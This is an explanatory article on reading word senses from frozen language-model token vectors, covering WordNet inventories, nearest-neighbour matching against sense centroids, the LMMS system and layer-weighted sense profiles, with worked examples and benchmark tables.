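# Reading word senses from language-model token vectors without disambiguation training

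## What are word senses and token vectors, and what counts as reading one from the other?

Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which of its meanings a word has in a given sentence. The noun "shot", for example, means an injection in "a flu shot", a throw in "a shot at the basket" and a small drink in "a shot of whisky". Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, adds the flight of an arrow and the range of a lighthouse beacon, and there are other senses too. Readers work out the meaning from the neighbouring words, mostly without noticing. The task is harder for computers, and Warren Weaver warned in a 1949 memorandum on machine translation that replacing words one by one would not be enough.

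A language model computes a separate list of numbers for each occurrence of a word, and the list depends on the sentence. If the numbers for "shot" differ in some regular way between sentences about a clinic and sentences about a bar, a simple rule might identify the sense from the numbers alone, without anyone training the model to disambiguate. Researchers tried this from 2016 onwards, and the early results rivalled those of systems built for the task, according to *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021).

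Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe learned only one vector (an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space) for each word form, so the injection, throw and drink senses of "shot" all shared a single point. Researchers call this the meaning conflation deficiency. It also distorts the positions of other words. "Mouse" has to lie near both "rat" and "keyboard", and because the distance between two points never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third, "rat" and "keyboard" end up closer together than their meanings warrant.

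### Senses and the dictionaries that list them

A word sense is one of the meanings a dictionary lists for a word. Linguists call a word homonymous if its meanings are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money, and polysemous if they are related, as with the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. Polysemy is much more common. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of English words are polysemous, with a smaller share homonymous. Disambiguation therefore mostly involves telling related meanings apart, such as those of "lamb" in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb".

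A sense inventory is the dictionary that fixes the list of senses each word has. For English it is nearly always WordNet, a hand-built database from Princeton. WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. Each synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and links to other synsets, above all to the more general concept over it (the animal sense of "mouse" links to "rodent"). A sense in WordNet is the pairing of a word with a synset. Version 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, 147,306 lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "run" for "ran") and 206,949 senses. That averages 1.4 senses per lemma, but most lemmas have only one sense and common words can have a great many. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, count 22 for the verb "keep", six of which concern possession and its transfer.

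Other people would divide a word's senses differently. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, gave two English speakers 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 20 ambiguous words and asked them to sort the uses as they saw fit, without a dictionary. On average the two distinguished 6.65 senses per word, compared with 9.85 in WordNet. An inventory also goes out of date. WordNet had six synsets for "corona", and none of them was the virus. A score against WordNet therefore partly measures agreement with WordNet's editors.

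Most read-outs also need sentences already labelled with word senses. The usual source is SemCor, a version of the Brown Corpus in which annotators tagged words with WordNet senses. It has about 226,000 labels in 352 documents, but they cover only 33,362 senses, or 16.1% of WordNet's senses. *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) reports a median of 2 labelled tokens per sense and a mean of 6.8. It also finds that 51.6% of the labelled word types have more than one sense.

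Researchers test on a collection that Raganato and colleagues put together from five earlier competitions, with all labels converted to WordNet 3.0. It contains 7,253 instances, each an occurrence of a word with a known correct sense.

| Part of speech | Instances | Candidate senses per instance | Most-frequent-sense baseline (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 4,300 | 4.8 | 67.6 |
| Verbs | 1,652 | 10.4 | 49.6 |
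| Adjectives | 955 | 3.8 | 73.1 |
| Adverbs | 346 | 3.1 | 80.5 |
| All | 7,253 | 5.8 | 64.8 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it equals plain accuracy for a system that answers every item. The most-frequent-sense baseline is the score for always choosing the sense labeled most often for a word in SemCor. It is surprisingly high, at 64.8, because a few senses account for most uses of a word. A score of 65 on this collection is therefore no evidence that a read-out responds to context. SemCor does not cover every test instance, so a system that learns only from SemCor and has no fallback cannot score above 91.5.

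The labels contain mistakes. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the collection that others had already corrected, had three lexicographers review the suspicious items, and then changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. They also used large language models to relabel SemCor. Three older systems, retrained on the new labels with no other change, gained several F1 points on test sets that had not been relabelled. On the corrected test set, the best current models choose the right sense about 95% of the time when the prompt lists the candidate senses from WordNet. That score is a useful comparison for others, but it measures the model's written answers, whereas a read-out uses the model's internal vectors.

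### From a sentence to a token vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "shot" comes to depend on "flu" or "whisky". A token vector is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one occurrence of a word. BERT-large, a much-studied model from Google, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. One occurrence of "shot" therefore has 24 token vectors, besides the starting one, and anyone reading a sense from them has to pick a layer or combine several. When the model splits a word into pieces, researchers usually average the vectors of the pieces.

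To compare two token vectors **a** and **b**, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

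A word's token vectors vary a great deal between sentences, but this variation alone doesn't seem enough to show that they encode its senses. Navigli reports Ethayarajh's finding that, in BERT, one fixed vector per word would account for less than 5% of the variance in that word's token vectors, and takes this as a strong sign that they encode fine-grained senses. But vectors can also change with context for reasons unrelated to meaning. Loureiro and colleagues mention work finding that BERT's vectors carry traces of sentence position. It would take a separate test to show whether the vectors encode senses, and in what form.

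Models also differ in how much of the sentence they can use. A masked model such as BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. An autoregressive model, such as GPT or Llama, learns by predicting the next token from the tokens before it, so a word's vector cannot reflect anything that comes after the word. The vector for "lamb" in "marinated lamb" can reflect "marinated", but the vector for "broke" in "broke the promise" cannot reflect "promise". Rivière and Trott worked with Pythia, a family of autoregressive models, so they discarded the verbs from a set of 672 sentence pairs and kept the 504 pairs with nouns.

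### How much supervision a read-out still uses

A frozen model is one whose weights stay unchanged after pretraining. A read-out is any rule that assigns a word sense to a token vector from a frozen model. This definition excludes systems such as GlossBERT, which continue to train BERT on pairs of sentences and definitions so that the model itself disambiguates words. A read-out can still use sense labels, and most methods that don't train the model to disambiguate do use them.

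| Needed besides the frozen model | Are weights fitted to sense labels? | Human-labelled sentences? | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained linear probe | Yes | Yes | Linear classifiers, learned projections |
| Labelled examples, only averaged or looked up | No | Yes | Sense vectors, nearest-neighbour matching |
| Definitions or automatic labels | No | Not in principle | Vectors from glosses, labels for one-sense words |
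| No sense labels | No | No | Clustering of a word's occurrences |

A linear probe is a linear classifier or projection trained on frozen vectors to find out what they encode. Because its weights are learned from labels, the probe may have learned the task itself, with little contribution from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, who assigned random labels to words, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and subtracted the score on this control task from the score on the real one. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for non-linear ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

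Nearest-neighbour matching requires no training. It stores token vectors from labelled sentences, or one average per sense, and picks the sense whose stored vector is closest to the new one. Belinkov calls methods that use distances or clusters "parameter-less" probes, and Loureiro and colleagues likewise separate learned probes from heuristic ones. Raganato and colleagues, however, group Context2Vec, a system of exactly this type, with conventional classifiers as supervised, because it takes its senses from the hand-labelled SemCor corpus. Both descriptions are accurate, since the model isn't trained to disambiguate but the method relies on hand-labelled sentences. The method can also depend on labels in a less visible way. Loureiro and colleagues, for example, also use labelled sentences to decide how much weight to give each layer.

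Definitions and automatic labels reduce the need for annotators. One method runs a gloss through the frozen model and averages the resulting vectors. Another uses words that have only one sense in WordNet, since every occurrence of such a word can be labeled automatically. A corpus built this way supplies 867,252 labels and, together with SemCor, covers 56.7% of WordNet's senses. In practice, systems mix these sources, so a score may not belong to any single row of the table. *LMMS Reloaded* describes one such case, the full LMMS system, which averages SemCor examples where it has them, uses vectors from related WordNet entries where it has none, and then adds the glosses.

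Methods that use no sense labels sort a word's occurrences into unnamed groups. They don't need a sense inventory either, but someone must match the groups to dictionary entries before comparing the result with WordNet.

Choosing a word's most frequent sense also relies on labelled text. The baseline of 64.8 comes from counting labels in SemCor. WordNet lists senses in an order based on sense-tagged text, and always choosing the first sense scores 65.2. Raganato and colleagues class that rule as knowledge-based, their term for methods that need no sense-labelled corpus, because the order already comes with the dictionary. Babelfy, one of the knowledge-based systems they tested, falls back on the first sense in 63% of instances. Any method with such a fallback gets part of its score from human labelling, even if it is described as label-free.

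### Information that is present and information that is used

If a read-out identifies the right sense nine times out of ten, the token vectors contain information from which a simple rule can recover the sense, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it predicts words. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the model on its own task, then fit the probe separately and score it without reference to the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may respond to something merely correlated with its target. For "shot", the probe might respond to the general topic, since a rule that detects medical text would correctly identify the injection sense most of the time.

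In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that can be read from its token vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

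The probe read fine-grained part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for the random control. The beginnings of phrases were almost as easy to read, at 85.1%, but removing that information left word prediction at 94.2%, marginally above the original 94.0%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with importance for the model. These figures come from vectors for words that BERT could see. When the words were hidden, as in pretraining, removing phrase beginnings lowered word prediction accuracy by 0.8 points, so the model may make some use of that information. None of the six properties was word sense, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about inferring that a model uses information because a probe can read it.

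There is less evidence about senses themselves. Rivière and Trott disabled attention heads that linked an ambiguous noun to the cue for its sense. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, this made the distances between token vectors match human judgments of relatedness less well than disabling other heads in the same layer did. In a model with 410 million parameters, the effect was tiny, and it disappeared in the best layer. The experiment identifies some of the components that put sense information into the vector. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information afterwards, because Rivière and Trott measured the effect by comparing token vectors.

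A more direct test is to move the vector from one sentence to another and see how the output changes. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports an experiment that took a model's internal state at one layer from a sentence with one meaning of a homonym, inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a sentence with the other meaning, and then ran the remaining layers. The overlap with the first sentence's predictions was about 0.34 after a swap in the early layers, just under 0.8 in the middle layers, and about 0.97 in the late layers. The late-layer figure is nearly inevitable, since a model computes its prediction from its final state. The middle-layer figure is better evidence that later processing depends on the state at those layers. However, the inserted state also carries everything else the model has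 encoded about the first sentence, so the swap alone cannot show how much of the effect comes from the word's sense.

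## How is a token vector matched against precomputed sense vectors?

Nearest-neighbour matching often compares a new token vector with one average vector per sense. A token vector contains information other than the sense, such as the topic of the sentence. Averaging cancels some of this information if the sentences behind each average vary enough. *Word Sense Disambiguation with LSTM* (2017) states the method's underlying assumption that people use a word in a given sense in similar contexts.

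### The procedure step by step

The first four steps happen once for each model.

1. Take a sentence in which an annotator has labelled a word with its sense, usually from SemCor, and run it through the frozen model.
2. Read off the model's numbers at the labelled word, from one layer or several combined. Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, added up the last four of BERT-large's 24 layers, a choice that later work replaced with layer weights.
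3. If the model has split the word into pieces, average the vectors of the pieces. BERT, for example, splits "multiplication" into "multi" and "plication". If the label covers a phrase, average over its words as well. This leaves one token vector for the occurrence.
4. Repeat this for every labelled sentence, then average all the token vectors that have the same sense label.

For a sense *s* with *n* labelled occurrences, whose token vectors are **c**₁ to **c**ₙ, the sense vector is

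**v**ₛ = (1/*n*) (**c**₁ + **c**₂ + … + **c**ₙ)

This average is also called the centroid of the token vectors. The remaining steps assign a sense to a new occurrence of a word *w*.

5. Compute its token vector **t** with the same model and the same layers.
6. Look up the lemma and part of speech of *w* in WordNet and list the senses given there. Call this list *S*(*w*).
7. Compute the cosine between **t** and the sense vector of each candidate, and choose the sense with the highest value.

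As a formula, with "arg max" meaning the candidate that makes the expression largest:

chosen sense = arg max cos(**t**, **v**ₛ), for *s* in *S*(*w*)

In steps 6 and 7, the rule compares **t** only with senses of the right lemma and part of speech. Loureiro and colleagues call this restricted form of matching "disambiguation" and use "matching" only for a search of the whole inventory.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so adding the four layers gives the same result as averaging them. But longer token vectors affect an average more than shorter ones, unless the researcher first scales them all to length 1.

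The amount of text given to the model also affects the result. Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan (2019), in *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations*, matched vectors from a smaller BERT that was given either only the sentence containing the word or that sentence plus one neighbouring sentence on each side. With the same matching rule, the extra sentences raised the average F1 from 71.0 to 72.3.

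### An invented example

In this invented example, a model produces vectors of three numbers instead of 1,024, and annotators have labelled four sentences containing the noun "bank", two with the financial sense and two with the river sense. In a new sentence, "bank" has the token vector **t** = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), which has length 0.877.

| Stored vector | Values | Dot product with **t** | Length | Cosine with **t** |
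|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, example 1 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.990 | 0.863 |
| Financial, example 2 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.73 | 0.860 | 0.967 |
| **Financial, average** | (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.74 | 0.917 | **0.920** |
| River, example 1 | (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.73 | 1.005 | 0.828 |
| River, example 2 | (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| **River, average** | (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.74 | 0.943 | **0.894** |

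For the financial average, the dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.74. The river average gives 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.16, which is also 0.74, so dot products alone cannot distinguish the two senses. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths. Because the river average is slightly longer, its cosine is 0.894, compared with 0.920 for the financial average, so the financial sense is the closer match. The angle from **t** is about 23 degrees to the financial average and 27 degrees to the river average.

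Both cosines are high, even though one of the senses must be wrong. This is partly because the third number, which represents what all occurrences of "bank" have in common, is 0.4 in every vector. It adds 0.16 to each dot product without helping to separate the senses. Without it, the cosines would be 0.901 and 0.869, which are lower and slightly further apart. Real token vectors have a similar property. Loureiro and colleagues cite Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 all lie within a narrow cone. A cosine of 0.92 therefore means little by itself, and the rule uses only the ranking of the candidates.

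### Averages compared with single examples

The other common method, *k*-nearest-neighbour search, stores every labelled token vector instead of averaging them. It finds the *k* stored vectors closest to the new one and chooses the sense that most of them are labelled with. In the invented example, the closest vector is the second financial one, at 0.967, so *k* = 1 gives the financial sense. With *k* = 2 the vote is tied, because the next closest is a river example at 0.950. With *k* = 3 the financial sense wins by two votes to one.

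A larger *k* makes the result less dependent on one odd sentence, but it also favours common senses. If a word has 50 labelled examples of one sense and two of another, the rarer sense can never win a vote among ten neighbours. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) therefore limits *k* for each word to the number of examples of its least common labelled sense, so only the two nearest examples would vote in this case. For values of *k* from 1 to 1,000, BERT's score varied by no more than 1.6 points on any of the four test sets, partly because the limit left an average of about three neighbours when the examples came from SemCor.

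Matching against single examples makes it possible to trace each decision. Wiedemann and colleagues could look up the training sentence that had determined an answer and see what it had in common with the new one. Errors often came from a shortage of examples. If a sense has only one or two labelled sentences, the closest stored vector may be close because the two sentences have a similar structure or subject, and its label may be wrong.

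Averaging reduces this risk but makes a stronger assumption about the shape of the data. Yuan, Richardson and colleagues (2016) listed two drawbacks in *Semi-supervised Word Sense Disambiguation with Neural Models*. First, one average per sense works best if the token vectors for that sense form a round cluster. If a sense has two typical kinds of context, its average may fall between them, where there are few real examples. Second, the method ignores how common each sense is, which is useful to know when the context gives few clues. Loureiro and Jorge, however, present it as a merit that their system works without explicit knowledge of sense frequencies. Frequency helps on a test set where common senses dominate, but a researcher who wants to know what the vectors encode has good reason to leave it out.

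The choice between the two methods probably matters less in practice than you would expect from these arguments. When a sense has only one labelled example, the average and the example are the same vector, and the median sense in SemCor has only two examples. Averages take less space to store, since they reduce about 226,000 token vectors to 33,362 sense vectors.

Neither method handles wrong labels well. When Yuan and colleagues replaced SemCor with OMSTI, a much larger corpus with automatically generated labels, their averaged vectors did worse on most of the tests. They suspected that noise in the labels outweighed the benefit of the extra data, and noted that a nearest-neighbour rule has no trained component that might learn to discount that noise.

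Papers in this literature use "nearest neighbour" both for matching against single examples and for matching against averages, which makes them easy to misread. Hadiwinoto and colleagues, for instance, match against single examples and cite ELMo as earlier work that did the same, although the ELMo experiment used averages.

### From context2vec to LMMS

Averaging a word's contexts to represent one of its senses is older than neural language models. *To lemmatize or not to lemmatize* (2019) traces the practice back at least to work by Schütze in 1998. Around 2016, better vectors became available for averaging.

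Yuan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, on about 100 billion words of news. They replaced one word in each sentence with a placeholder and trained the network to predict it. At first they compared senses by the words the network predicted. For "stock" in a sentence about employee pay, the top predictions included "equity" and "shares", while for "vegan stock" in a soup they included "vegetables" and "meats". A new sentence about receiving stock in a reorganised company produced "shares", "equity" and "investments", which overlapped most with the financial examples. The researchers then replaced the word lists with the internal vector from which the network computed its predictions. They averaged these vectors for each sense and compared a new sentence's vector with each average by cosine. The word lists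 help explain why this works, since a model that predicts missing words has to encode what could fill the gap, and different senses of a word usually have different substitutes.

Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan (2016), in *context2vec*, used two LSTMs, one reading from the left up to the target word and the other from the right, and a small network that combined their outputs into a vector of 600 numbers. To disambiguate a word, they searched the labelled examples of the same lemma and copied the sense of the single closest one, without averaging. The choice of vectors can change which example is closest. For a sentence saying that work in Uganda and Romania "adds a wider perspective", averages of the surrounding words' fixed vectors retrieved a sentence about Poland and Hungary in which ministers "added" a remark, apparently because both sentences named countries. The context2vec vectors retrieved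 a sentence with the right sense, in which themes in art "add" interest for the viewer.

Both of these 2016 systems leave out the target word, so their vectors represent the context around the word rather than the word itself. Leaving it out can lose information. When Yuan and colleagues hid the last word of "I fell asleep at work", their model predicted "night", and a vector that fits "night" is a poor guide to the sense of "work".

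ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), computes its vector at the word itself and has two stacked layers in each reading direction. Peters and colleagues ran SemCor through the model, averaged the vectors for each sense and chose the sense whose average was nearest to the word's vector, much as in the steps above. For lemmas absent from SemCor, they used WordNet's first sense. In their examples for "play", the nearest neighbour in SemCor of a sentence about a spectacular baseball play was another sentence about sporting play, and a sentence about a Broadway play was matched with one about actors in a successful play.

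Loureiro and Jorge then repeated the ELMo procedure with BERT instead. That change alone raised the score by more than five points and beat every earlier system in their comparison, including several trained specifically for disambiguation. Their own system, LMMS (short for the paper's title), uses the same matching rule but has a vector for every sense in WordNet.

### Senses with no labelled example

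Most WordNet senses have no labelled example in SemCor. Without a vector, a sense can never be chosen, and falling back to a word's first sense ignores the sentence. LMMS gives each missing sense the average of the vectors of related senses in WordNet. It does this in three passes, from close relatives to distant ones, and each pass can use the vectors filled in by the previous one.

| Pass | What a sense still without a vector receives | Share of WordNet senses with a vector afterwards |
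|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | The average of its own token vectors | 16.1% |
| Synonyms | The average of the other senses in its synset | 27.0% |
| Hypernyms | The average of the synsets directly under the same more general concept | 74.7% |
| Lexical categories | The average of all synsets in its broad category | 100% |

For example, in WordNet, "dog" and "domestic dog" belong to the same synset, so if only "dog" had labelled examples, "domestic dog" would receive a copy of its vector. "Pug" is in a separate synset, with "dog" as its hypernym, or more general concept. If "pug" had no examples and no synonyms with examples, it would receive the average of the vectors for the other synsets directly below "dog". If there were no such vectors either, it would receive the average for the animal category, one of 45 such categories in WordNet.

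The hypernym pass provides vectors for nearly half of all senses, more than any other pass. It goes up only one level. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados (2020), in *Don't Neglect the Obvious*, note that the method ignores all the more general concepts above that level, so a sense whose immediate relatives have no vectors gets the vector for its broad category.

These copied vectors improve disambiguation. Without a fallback to the most frequent sense, the BERT version's F1 rose from 68.9 with labelled examples alone to 73.8 with all three passes. But the copies depend on the quality of the vectors they come from. With ELMo's vectors, the finished LMMS system scored lower than simple matching with a most-frequent-sense fallback.

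#### Why different senses can end up with the same vector

Copying can give different senses identical vectors. For example, if "pug" and another dog breed both lack labelled examples, both receive the average of the same relatives' vectors. At the category level, thousands of senses may share one average. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados found that only 22% of the vectors produced from SemCor in this way belonged to a single sense.

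In restricted matching, a shared vector is a problem only if both senses belong to the same word. Copying a vector between synonyms doesn't cause this problem, because a synset lists each lemma only once. Copying within a broad category can, for example when a noun has two senses that both denote artefacts and neither has labelled relatives nearby. Both senses then receive the average vector for artefacts, so their cosines with any token vector are equal and the rule cannot distinguish them in any sentence.

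Fewer senses share a vector when more of them have labelled examples. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados labelled words that have only one sense in WordNet, such as the noun "keypad", in text from the web and Wikipedia. These words need no disambiguation, but their vectors contribute to the averages that neighbouring senses receive. To avoid false labels, they discarded occurrences that were names, such as "Inception" when it refers to the film. With these examples added, the share of unique vectors rose from 22% to 68%. Disambiguation improved much less, by about half a point of F1 for BERT. One example per word gave most of the gain, and performance stopped improving after two.

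#### Adding a vector for the definition

LMMS also uses WordNet's definitions, which are different for different synsets. For each sense it builds a short text from the word, all the words in the synset and the gloss. The verb sense that "race" and "run" share gives two such texts:

- for "race": "race - run, race - compete in a race"
- for "run": "run - run, race - compete in a race"

The frozen model processes the definition text like any other sentence, and the average of all the text's token vectors becomes the definition vector. Each text starts with the word being defined, so even synonyms get slightly different vectors. Adding the definition vectors therefore distinguishes two senses that received the same copied average.

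There are two ways of combining the example vector **v**ₛ with the definition vector **d**ₛ. In the 2019 version, Loureiro and Jorge scaled both to length 1 and joined them end to end, giving 2,048 numbers. A token vector has only 1,024, so they repeated it to make the lengths match, as they also did in *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge* (2019), where they used the system to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The repetition looks odd, but the result is simple. The cosine of the joined vectors is the mean of the two separate cosines:

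½ [cos(**t**, **v**ₛ) + cos(**t**, **d**ₛ)]

A sense therefore scores well if the new occurrence resembles both its examples and its definition. Loureiro and colleagues later averaged the two scaled vectors instead, which keeps the size at 1,024. The cosine is then the sum in the brackets divided by the length of **v**ₛ + **d**ₛ, with both vectors scaled. That length is greater when the two vectors point in similar directions, so for the same sum, a sense whose vectors are less alike scores slightly higher. In the 2019 tests, joining the vectors scored 75.4 and averaging them scored 75.0. Definition vectors alone reached only 58.7, below the most-frequent-sense baseline, so definitions are useful mainly as a supplement to the labelled examples.

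### What the lemma restriction contributes

The dictionary lookup in step 6 excludes nearly every wrong answer before the rule computes any cosine. WordNet has 206,949 senses, but Loureiro and Jorge report that no word in their tests had more than 59 candidates, and the average on the standard test collection is 5.8. If all senses are equally likely, it takes about 17.7 yes-or-no questions to single out one sense from the whole of WordNet, and about 2.5 from 5.8 candidates. Knowing the lemma and part of speech therefore replaces about 15 of the 17.7 questions, and the token vector is needed for the rest.

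Picking at random from each candidate list would give the right sense at least 17% of the time on this collection, compared with about once in 200,000 tries over the full inventory. For a word with only one sense, the answer is correct whatever the vector contains.

Restricting candidate senses by part of speech as well as lemma helps. The basic version of Wiedemann and colleagues' method restricts them by lemma alone, so it can match a noun to a verb sense of the same word, or the reverse. HyperAI's leaderboard page *word sense disambiguation on semeval 2007* lists that version at 60.9 and one that also uses part of speech at 63.2. Loureiro and Jorge saw the same weakness when they removed both restrictions and matched each token vector against all of WordNet. Even after they added fixed word vectors to help with this harder task, their method matched about 20% of verbs to adjective senses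 and another 9% to noun senses.

The standard test data includes the correct lemma and part of speech. For other text, a separate program has to supply both. If it mistakes a verb for a noun, the right sense won't be among the candidates, so comparing the token vector with them can't find it.

The restriction also hides some faults in the stored vectors. Loureiro and colleagues point out that "eat" could lie closer to "sleep" than to "drink" without causing an error, because an occurrence of one of these verbs is never matched against senses of the other two.

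## Which layers carry the sense, and what is a sense profile?

Matching needs one vector per occurrence, but a model computes one at every layer. The 2019 version of LMMS summed BERT-large's last four layers, and several later systems copied that choice. To test it, Loureiro and colleagues scored every layer of 14 models separately and found that no fixed set of layers suits all of them. Their resulting system, LMMS-SP, replaces the fixed set with a sense profile, a set of layer weights for one model, derived from how well each layer matches senses.

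### Scoring each layer

The models were six versions of BERT, four of ALBERT, two of RoBERTa and two of XLNet. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained on more text, and ALBERT saves space by sharing weights between layers. XLNet differs most from the others because it learns by predicting a sentence's words in varying orders instead of filling in hidden words.

For each layer, Loureiro and colleagues averaged SemCor's labelled examples into sense vectors and matched new token vectors from the same layer against them. They left out definitions and vectors copied from related senses, since these could have blurred the differences between layers. The new token vectors came from sentences in MASC, another hand-labelled corpus, so the standard test collection was not used to choose layers. After they discarded every sentence containing a sense that SemCor lacks, 14,645 labelled words remained.

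The table gives F1 scores for restricted matching, with the lemma and part of speech known. Layers are numbered from the input, and all four models have 24.

| Model | Starting vector | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 53 | 69 | 71 | 75 | 72 |
| XLNet-large | 51 | 73 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RoBERTa-large | 53 | 73 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 54 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 64 |

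The starting vectors score above 50 even though they contain almost nothing about the sentence, because the dictionary lookup leaves few candidates, sometimes only one. Context therefore adds roughly 20 points.

The final layer was not the best in any of the 14 models, and in these four it scored three to five points below the layer before it. The best layer varied between models. It was the second-to-last in five of the six BERT models, layer 8 of 24 in XLNet-large, and layer 10 of 12 in the smaller XLNet. Loureiro and colleagues could not explain these differences, and suggested that even trivial run-time settings might contribute.

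The final layer may be weak because it has to supply the model's prediction. Loureiro and colleagues cite work by Voita and others on masked models, in which the lower layers represent which word is present, the middle layers hold something more general, and the top layers reconstruct the word's identity. Loureiro and colleagues looked for this pattern in ALBERT-xxlarge with the sentence "The square was absolutely crowded." The middle layers separated the public square most clearly from the shape and the mathematical operation, while the last layers looked more like the first ones. They offered this single example only as possible support.

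Earlier evidence from BERT supports this. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on each layer to recognise 34 broad classes, such as whether "Apple" is an organisation or a food. Scores rose quickly in the lower layers, with a gain of 4 points between layers 0 and 1 alone, and the top two layers added very little. Zhao and colleagues concluded that those two layers mainly help predict hidden words. Context can thus have its strongest effect in the lower layers even though the best layer for reading the result is much higher.

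### From layer scores to weights

A sense profile turns the layer scores into weights with a softmax, a function that makes any list of numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. If layer *l* has the score *s*ₗ, its weight is

*w*ₗ = exp(*s*ₗ / *T*) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all layers *k* and the scores are fractions, so an F1 of 75 counts as 0.75. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the weights favour the best layers. Suppose a model had only two layers, with scores of 0.75 and 0.74. At *T* = 0.005, the exponents are 150 and 148. Only their difference matters, so the better layer's weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88.

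| Temperature | Difference between exponents | Weight of the layer scoring 0.75 | Weight of the layer scoring 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

At a temperature of 0.005, each additional point of F1 multiplies a layer's weight by about 7.4, compared with an increase of about 10% at 0.1. For BERT-large, the rounded scores imply that layers 22 and 23 each receive about 46% of the total weight at 0.005, and the final layer about 0.1%. At 0.1, no layer would receive more than about 6.5%.

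The weights then apply on both sides of the comparison. If **t**ₗ is the new occurrence's vector at layer *l*, and **c**ᵢₗ is the vector of the *i*-th labelled example at that layer, then

**t** = Σₗ *w*ₗ **t**ₗ

**v**ₛ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₗ *w*ₗ **c**ᵢₗ

The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Sense vectors and token vectors need the same layer weights, because a sense vector taken mostly from layer 23 would be a poor reference point for a token vector taken mostly from layer 8. The formula leaves the layers' vectors at their original lengths, so a layer with longer vectors has more influence than its weight alone would give it.

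Loureiro and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.002 to 1. For restricted matching, 0.002 and 0.005 did about as well as the single best layer. They recommended 0.005 because it spreads the weights over more layers, which makes them less likely to overfit the validation data. For unrestricted matching, they recommended 0.1.

These are the validation scores for the variant they selected from each family:

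| Model | Matching | Last four layers added up | Best single layer | Recommended profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Restricted | 73.8 | 74.7 (layer 23 of 24) | 74.5 |
| XLNet-large | Restricted | 66.5 | 72.7 (layer 8 of 24) | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Restricted | 74.1 | 74.9 (layer 15 of 24) | 74.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Restricted | 72.4 | 73.8 (layer 7 of 12) | 73.4 |
| BERT-large | Unrestricted | 57.7 | 63.8 (layer 11 of 24) | 64.5 |
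| XLNet-large | Unrestricted | 28.0 | 63.6 (layer 7 of 24) | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Unrestricted | 64.1 | 65.3 (layer 8 of 24) | 66.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Unrestricted | 65.8 | 65.8 (layer 4 of 12) | 66.2 |

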